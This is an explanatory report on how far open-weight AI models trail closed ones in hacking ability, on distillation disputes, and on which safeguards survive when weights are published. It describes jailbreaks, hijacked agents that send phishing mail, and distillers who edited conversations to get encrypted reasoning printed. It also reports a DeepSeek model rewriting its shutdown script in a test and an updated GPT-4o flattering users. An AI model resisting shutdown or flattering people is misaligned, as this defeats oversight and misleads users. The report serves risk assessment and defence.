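The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. Their results appeared on 23 July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave scores but no lag in months:

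| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full control of the target program on ExploitBench | Not stated | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target.

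UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based the model's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so that score has a wide margin of error.

The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on other tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models had first done this some months earlier, in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models look for flaws in real systems, and the best closed models remained more reliable on the hardest tests.

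### The newest measurements

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 in the summer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed it six to seven months behind closed models on a hacking index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compared it to Claude Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a rival's model, but in September CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

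The latest official result is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, which makes the lag about five months. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

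*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Neither model completed the hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

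General indexes tend to give shorter lags. Raschka found a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3 at release and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, which came out on 1 December. The figures do not show a steady decline, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

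### Why the estimates differ

The same model can have several lags:

| Open-weight model | Measurement | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
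| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI, three simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general index | 64 days |

Even within hacking, whether there appears to be a lag depends on the task tested. In Z.ai's published scores, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 at detecting software flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. It lost by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks.

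In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of every period. Once most models score close to 100% on an easy test, it can no longer separate them, and a new model seems to have caught up. A very hard test can't separate old models, because they all score near zero.

Token limits can stop a model before it finishes a task. UK AISI repeated its narrow tests on its full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. A dollar limit might have changed the results more, because one Opus 4.5 run on the network costs as much as about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra runs help a model that succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did, but do little for one that always stalls at the same step.

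Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's full ability. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place, but a determined attacker could remove them and fine-tune the model for hacking, as OpenAI did in its tests of gpt-oss.

CAISI switched off the safeguards that run around the closed models. This is the right way to compare ability, but ordinary customers do not get the models without them, so the lag in what an attacker can use may be shorter.

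The dates used to measure the lag are uncertain too. Public estimates usually count from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the capability for months. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their best models, so its estimate may understate the lag. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies can compare these with the closed developers' unreleased models. The end date can be either when an open-weight model is first offered as a service or when its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October and published the weights in November.

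The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI counts it as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. If the rule instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

Most of these figures also describe very large models. Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, so its lag applies to people who can rent such machines or use a hosting service. For models that fit on a consumer graphics card, a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of up to a year.

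### How the lag can shrink while the score gap grows

The score gap between the best open-weight and closed models on a given day is roughly the time lag between them multiplied by the speed at which closed models improve. The gap can therefore grow even as the lag shrinks. If closed models gain two points a month and open-weight models are eight months behind, the gap is 16 points. If closed models speed up to six points a month and the lag falls to five months, the gap grows to 30 points.

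Something similar happened in CAISI's software tests in 2026. Its estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, the gap to the best publicly available model in CAISI's comparison grew from seven points to 12. On CAISI's capture-the-flag hacking challenges, the gap narrowed from 39 points to 31.

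General scores show why it is useful to measure the gap in both months and points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

What an attacker can do with a downloaded model depends on how capable the model is, not on how far it trails the frontier. UK AISI found in December that open-weight models had become more capable although their lag had hardly changed. People with access to the best closed models, including defenders who use the lag to prepare, have an advantage that depends on both the gap in scores and the length of the lag in months.

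## How efficiency and distillation spread capability

A capability that only a few companies can afford to build often comes within reach of many others a few years later. One cause is improving efficiency, which keeps making it cheaper to train and run a model of a given ability. Another is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

### Why a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

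In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise images in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such falls to better training methods, which reach the same performance with fewer calculations, and better hardware, which does more calculations per dollar.

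For language models, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares this with a guess of fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an academic estimate of threefold. The academic estimate is based on the prices of running models and Epoch AI's on the compute used to train them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hardware improves more slowly, with Pilz and colleagues citing a doubling of GPU performance per dollar about every two years.

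Two other changes mainly make models cheaper to run. One is lower numerical precision, which means rounding each weight from 16 bits to eight or four. Rounding to four bits cuts the memory needed for the weights by three quarters. Moderate rounding usually does little damage to a model's answers, but extreme rounding does a lot.

The other is a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the weights for each token. Beam, an open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It therefore does less than a twentieth of the calculation it would do using all of them.

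*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition between sellers. *The Hardware Stood Still* reports a comparison that excludes the effects of competition and most hardware progress. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory from May 2024 to May 2026. Over those two years, the top score among open-weight models that fitted on it rose from 10 to 47 on a widely used index, according to Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face.

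A model that is cheaper to train is not always cheaper to use. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that this makes training compute a poorer guide to their total cost. A small model may match an older, larger one only by writing far more tokens.

### The access effect and the performance effect

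Pilz and colleagues describe the link between money and performance with a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts it into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance, *p*. Better hardware raises f_h and better methods raise f_a. This has two consequences:

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more parties can reach it.
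- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance, so the parties with the largest budgets reach new levels first.

Suppose better methods halve the compute needed to train a given model every eight months, and the price of compute halves every two years. After two years, training the model takes an eighth of the compute at half the price, so it costs a sixteenth as much. A model that cost $160 million to train would then cost $10 million. A company that still spent $160 million could train a model that would have cost about $2.6 billion two years earlier.

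The access effect explains why small open-weight models, which people can run without a host, keep reaching levels of capability that once required a data centre. The performance effect explains why new capabilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear first in the largest models, most of which are closed. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing the biggest spenders, "at least for a time". Those developers can also use their lead to prepare defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work less well in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

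The leaders' advantage grows if they increase their spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret, and it shrinks as performance on a task approaches a level beyond which improvement hardly matters. For misuse, this means that once a model is good enough for a particular crime, further progress at the frontier does not make the crime harder, and the access effect keeps lowering the cost of committing it.

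Publishing a large model's weights spreads capability faster because other people don't have to pay to train the model themselves. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would also avoid that cost.

### How much memory the weights need

To find the memory that a model's weights occupy, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter and divide by eight, the number of bits in a byte. The last column below uses accelerators, or data-centre AI chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each:

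| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Accelerators needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes | 4 |
| A small model | 20 billion | 40 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes | 1, or a laptop |

Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 104 billion parameters it uses for each token would take up only 52 gigabytes, but the others must be in memory too.

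These figures cover only the weights. Running a model also takes memory for the text it is processing and for the software that runs it. For a model on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI assumes about 6.6 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens of text and another two for the software. On these assumptions, the 20-billion-parameter model needs nearly twice as much memory in total as its weights take up.

Owners of smaller machines can keep some of the weights in slower memory and load them when needed. This usually makes the model much slower, which matters little for a single answer but is a serious problem when generating millions of tokens. Lower precision and slower memory therefore make the division between small and large models less clear, but a 140-fold difference in size remains.

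### Frontier performance on one consumer card

Epoch AI most recently estimated, in August 2025, that the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card match the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming product with 32 gigabytes of memory that sold for under $2,500.

Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that would fit. With weights stored at about four bits each, the limit was 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then collected scores for the best models under these limits and for the best models of any size, drew a straight trend line through each group, and measured the average distance in time between the lines:

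| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, is typical. It scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, one point below OpenAI's o1 from seven months earlier.

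The four measures overlap because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

None of the four measures tests hacking or laboratory work. The estimate probably applies best to misuse that depends on written knowledge, which is close to what GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro measure. It is a poor guide to long attacks. Even GLM-5.2, a far larger model, lagged further behind on UK AISI's simulated network than on AISI's short hacking tasks.

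Long tasks also need more working memory. Epoch AI calculates that 20,000 tokens of text would take about 15 gigabytes instead of 6.6. On an RTX 5090, that would leave room for a model of roughly 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion, unless the user compressed the working memory.

Ahmad Osman's forecast, reported by AI Engineer (2026), also suggests a longer lag for demanding work. Osman expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and calls this conservative. Since GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, the forecast implies that this level of skill would take nearly two years to get from a closed model to a gaming card. Nobody has published a measurement of this lag for dangerous skills.

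### How distillation works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In outline, a developer:

1. chooses a student that has already learned language and general knowledge from ordinary training;
2. collects questions and tasks in the areas where the student should improve;
3. sends them to the teacher and saves its responses;
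4. discards wrong or poor responses;
5. trains the student to produce similar responses, then tests it and repeats the process where it is still weak.

The student learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour without receiving the teacher's weights. This usually costs far less than developing the same skill independently. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or generate new training tasks for it.

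Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and open-weight developers can also use each other's models. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The distilled model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's data, while Alibaba's own version of the small model scored 47%. Distillation strengthens the access effect by transferring skills from a model that needs a server to one that fits on a consumer graphics card.

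The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. According to Xu (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic tested students on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A student that learned from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one that learned from summaries scored 71.8%. Closed developers therefore try to hide their models' reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is why Google stopped showing users its Gemini models' reasoning.

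### The accusations against Alibaba and Moonshot

The dispute is over distillation without the teacher's permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids customers to use it to train rival models. It has accused several Chinese companies of doing so through networks of fake accounts. The largest numbers concern Alibaba and Moonshot AI, where an exchange is one request and its response:

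| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added together. Lawfare and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, report that the figure for the earlier period comes from a letter to US lawmakers, which also included a count of more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

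Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the most detail. It alleges that Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to each request, and used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot allegedly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts.

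On 22 July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios separately alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

#### The companies' answers

Moonshot had not publicly responded to the February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied to Kratsios on social media that Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who objected that the officials had shown no evidence and that copyright does not protect a model's outputs.

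Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

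#### Weighing the evidence

The evidence of large-scale harvesting is fairly strong, although nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes matching internet addresses, technical data in the requests that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. The September account adds specific methods and dates. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without the underlying records. The user accounts involved are also hard to assign to one company, because Anthropic found that some of those Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

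Evidence of harvesting does not show how much the data improved a finished model. Xian's argument makes it implausible that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from Fable 5, even allowing for Fable's initial launch in June, but it does not rule out a late round of training on Fable's outputs or earlier use of other Claude models. In the ten-day episode, most forwarded requests went to Claude Opus, not Fable.

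Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, argues that Kimi K3's performance came from new technical designs, which it says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. That is good evidence of Moonshot's own engineering, but a company can design a new kind of model and still train it partly on a competitor's outputs.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes Kimi K3's uneven results as a sign of distillation. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers might do well on general tests and badly at hacking, as Kimi K3 did. This is weak evidence, because hacking may be harder to learn. Anthropic's research also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities from exchanges that contain little dangerous material, because general reasoning helps with those abilities too.

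### The counter-measures of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%.

One measure against distillation protects Claude's reasoning. When Claude works through a problem for an API customer, the customer receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the earlier conversation has been changed. Customers can choose to continue without the old reasoning. For most of the models covered, the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August, but for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos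 5.2 it applies to everyone.

Anthropic also uses classifiers to catch attempts to extract reasoning. According to Xu, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic charges for the blocked requests and lowers usage limits for accounts with repeated attempts. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. In doing so, it turned away paying customers who had used trillions of tokens, and some legitimate developers had to change their software.

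The 90 to 99% figure is Anthropic's early estimate and can include only the harvesting Anthropic detects. Even a large reduction may leave distillers with enough exchanges to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Distillers can also turn to other companies' models, which is why Anthropic urged competitors to adopt similar defences.

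### How much of the lag distillation explains

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow, which partly defeats US export controls. In his view, distillation can bring them within a few months of the US frontier but not level with it.

Distillation involves a delay because a developer can't start collecting a teacher model's outputs until it has access to the teacher, and it then needs time to train and test the student model. The delay can be short. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

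Distillation seems to be only part of the reason open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was already near the frontier in 2024, well before the campaigns that Anthropic describes, and Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag did not shrink as the reported harvesting grew. But the lag might have grown without distillation, because closed developers were spending more.

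Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to reconcile with the view that distillation explains most of the catching up. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks, but Anthropic had reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, could still have gained general reasoning skills by distilling other Claude models.

To measure the effect directly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the harvested outputs. No accused company has published such a test. Anthropic's comparison found that training on full reasoning instead of summaries added several points on one coding benchmark, but both student models were trained on Claude's outputs, so it doesn't show how a model would perform without them.

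The October measures may provide better evidence. If distillation explains most of the catching up, open-weight models that began training after October should fall further behind, unless distillers switch to other teacher models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to test this, since Moonshot could have collected its training data before the measures took effect. For now, the most defensible conclusion is that distillation shortens the lag by an unknown amount, and that stopping it would slow the spread of capability but not end it, because the access effect would continue.

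## Which safeguards survive release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the safeguards built into the weights are released with them, while the rest remain on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, which may remove the built-in safeguards.

### Inside the weights and around the model

Developers build some safeguards into the weights. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

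Other safeguards run on the host's computers, outside the model. Input filters check a request before it reaches the model, and output filters check the answer before it reaches the user. A host can also verify customers' identities, watch accounts for signs of abuse, ban customers and fix faults found after launch. CAISI calls the safeguards in the weights "model-level" and those around the model "system-level".

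Publication affects each safeguard differently:

| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Stays in the file, but users can often reverse it easily |
| Removal of dangerous training data | In the weights | Stays, and is harder to reverse, but users can supply the missing material |
| Training to resist tampering | In the weights | Stays, but has given way fairly quickly in outside tests |
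| Input and output filters | Around the model | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use them |
| Monitoring | Around the model | The developer sees only the use of its own service |
| Account bans and identity checks | Around the model | Each host can apply them to its own customers; they do not affect people who run the model themselves |
| Later repairs | Around the model or in new weights | The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work |

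A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add its own filters, monitoring and identity checks, but a person who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out.

### How often models refuse

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on "dual-use" biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, though refusing that often also blocks legitimate security work.

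However, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests for help with hacking that CAISI gave it in July 2026. Each request had a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model still refused most of them when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get a model to answer what it would normally decline. CAISI used the most effective of the 30 publicly known jailbreaks it had tried.

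CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack but state no malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. Its training seems to have taught it to react more to stated bad intentions than to the danger of the task, which would also explain SaferAI's result.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models, and in more detail, although it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how fully, not whether the answers were correct.

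CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters, as someone who downloaded the model might. It tested the US models with the filters that apply to ordinary customers. The comparison fairly reflects what each group of users encounters, but it does not show whether the US companies' refusal training is better than Z.ai's, because the filters may have blocked many of the requests.

UK AISI found something similar in its own hacking tests. The safeguards of recent open-weight models barely hindered its work. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused requests, but its refusals did not persist.

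#### The DeepSeek figures from 2025

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, evaluated three DeepSeek models against four from the US. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

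CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. Weak safeguards in an open-weight model can therefore also harm its honest users.

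These figures describe models from 2025, and some later models are better protected. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in 2026 and none succeeded, though the model withstood fewer rounds of automated attack than closed US models did. One of the four US models in the 2025 evaluation, gpt-oss, is open-weight, so the contrast that year was not simply between open-weight and closed models.

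#### Developers differ more than the two kinds of model do

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected scores from a Stanford University safety benchmark. One part of it, HarmBench, tests how models respond to harmful requests. A score of 1 is the best possible:

| Model | Kind | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.98 |
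| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Open-weight | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Closed | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | Closed | 0.40 |

Closed models have both the best and the worst scores, so a developer's effort seems to matter more than openness for how a model behaves at release. For an open-weight model, though, the score applies only to the weights as published. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using only prompts and did not alter the weights, so it treats its refusal results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

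### One model with and without filters

Comparisons between companies mix the effects of filters and training, but a test of one DeepSeek model separates the two. DeepSeek hired Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, to evaluate the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that Concordia AI ran 36 evaluations: 16 of dangerous capabilities, 13 of the model's behaviour and seven of its resistance to attack.

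Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model broke safety rules much more often without filters than through a filtered service. Jailbreaks that testers adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Filters improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

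The filters also affected how the model behaved when nobody was trying to misuse it. In a test of whether it would allow itself to be switched off, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test.

DeepSeek paid for the work, but the fee was fixed in advance, and Concordia AI says DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or approving the findings. A more important limitation is that Concordia AI only prompted the model and did not alter its weights. The results without filters therefore show what someone gets by running the published weights unchanged. Someone who also removed the refusal training could get more.

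With its filters on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That result is relevant to DeepSeek's own customers but not to people who download the model, because the download doesn't include the filters. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek now plans to test models with the filters off before publishing their weights.

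### How well closed models hold up

Closed models' safeguards fail too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the safety research group FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four closed models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest.

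Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran. At an estimated cost below $14,000, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model, meaning a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not withstand the attacks, and The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two models. An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough, so strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI prevent little if a rival's model can do the same job.

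Defenders of closed release reply that xAI and Google can repair their models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give an example from April 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

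The reply is right about what happens after a repair, but a repair doesn't undo earlier harm, and it depends on the host finding the fault and choosing to fix it. Blocking one jailbreak achieves little when a model has hundreds that work. Even while a jailbreak still works, though, a host can notice the abuse and close the account.

Hosted fine-tuning exposes closed models to some of the same tampering as open-weight models. In several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers weakened a model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service. Developers can inspect the examples that customers submit, but they cannot yet reliably detect harmful ones that are disguised.

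### Why refusal training is easy to undo

According to Casper and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning has consistently undone the best existing safety training within dozens of steps, each covering a small batch of examples. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken a model's refusals.

This seems to be because refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it is trained on trillions of tokens of general text. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far less data.

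In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it in biology, chemistry and hacking for two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that it widened as the models got larger.

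Fine-tuning a large model requires data-centre hardware, but this requirement offers limited protection because one well-equipped person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for others, who need only enough hardware to run it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

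### Removing dangerous material from training data

Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. One solution is to keep the model from acquiring it by filtering documents on, for example, the production of biological weapons out of the training data before pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering information about biological threats out of training data. A review by Casper and colleagues reports that the filter worked in several stages and needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats and withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning intended to restore that knowledge. O'Brien co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent judgement of the method.

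The filter's main drawback was that it also removed many harmless documents. Researchers do not yet know in general how much removing material from one field weakens a model in others. A developer may not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run, and may then have to start again.

Filtering training data appears to have a lasting effect when developers remove a whole area of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Differences in method may explain these mixed results, but developers often do not report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it, so outsiders can't easily compare the results.

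Hacking is probably the hardest kind of misuse to prevent by filtering training data. Fixing a software flaw requires understanding how an attacker would use it, so a model that had learned nothing about attacks would be of little use to defenders. Filtering is more promising against biological misuse, because a developer can remove more of the dangerous material without losing what most customers want.

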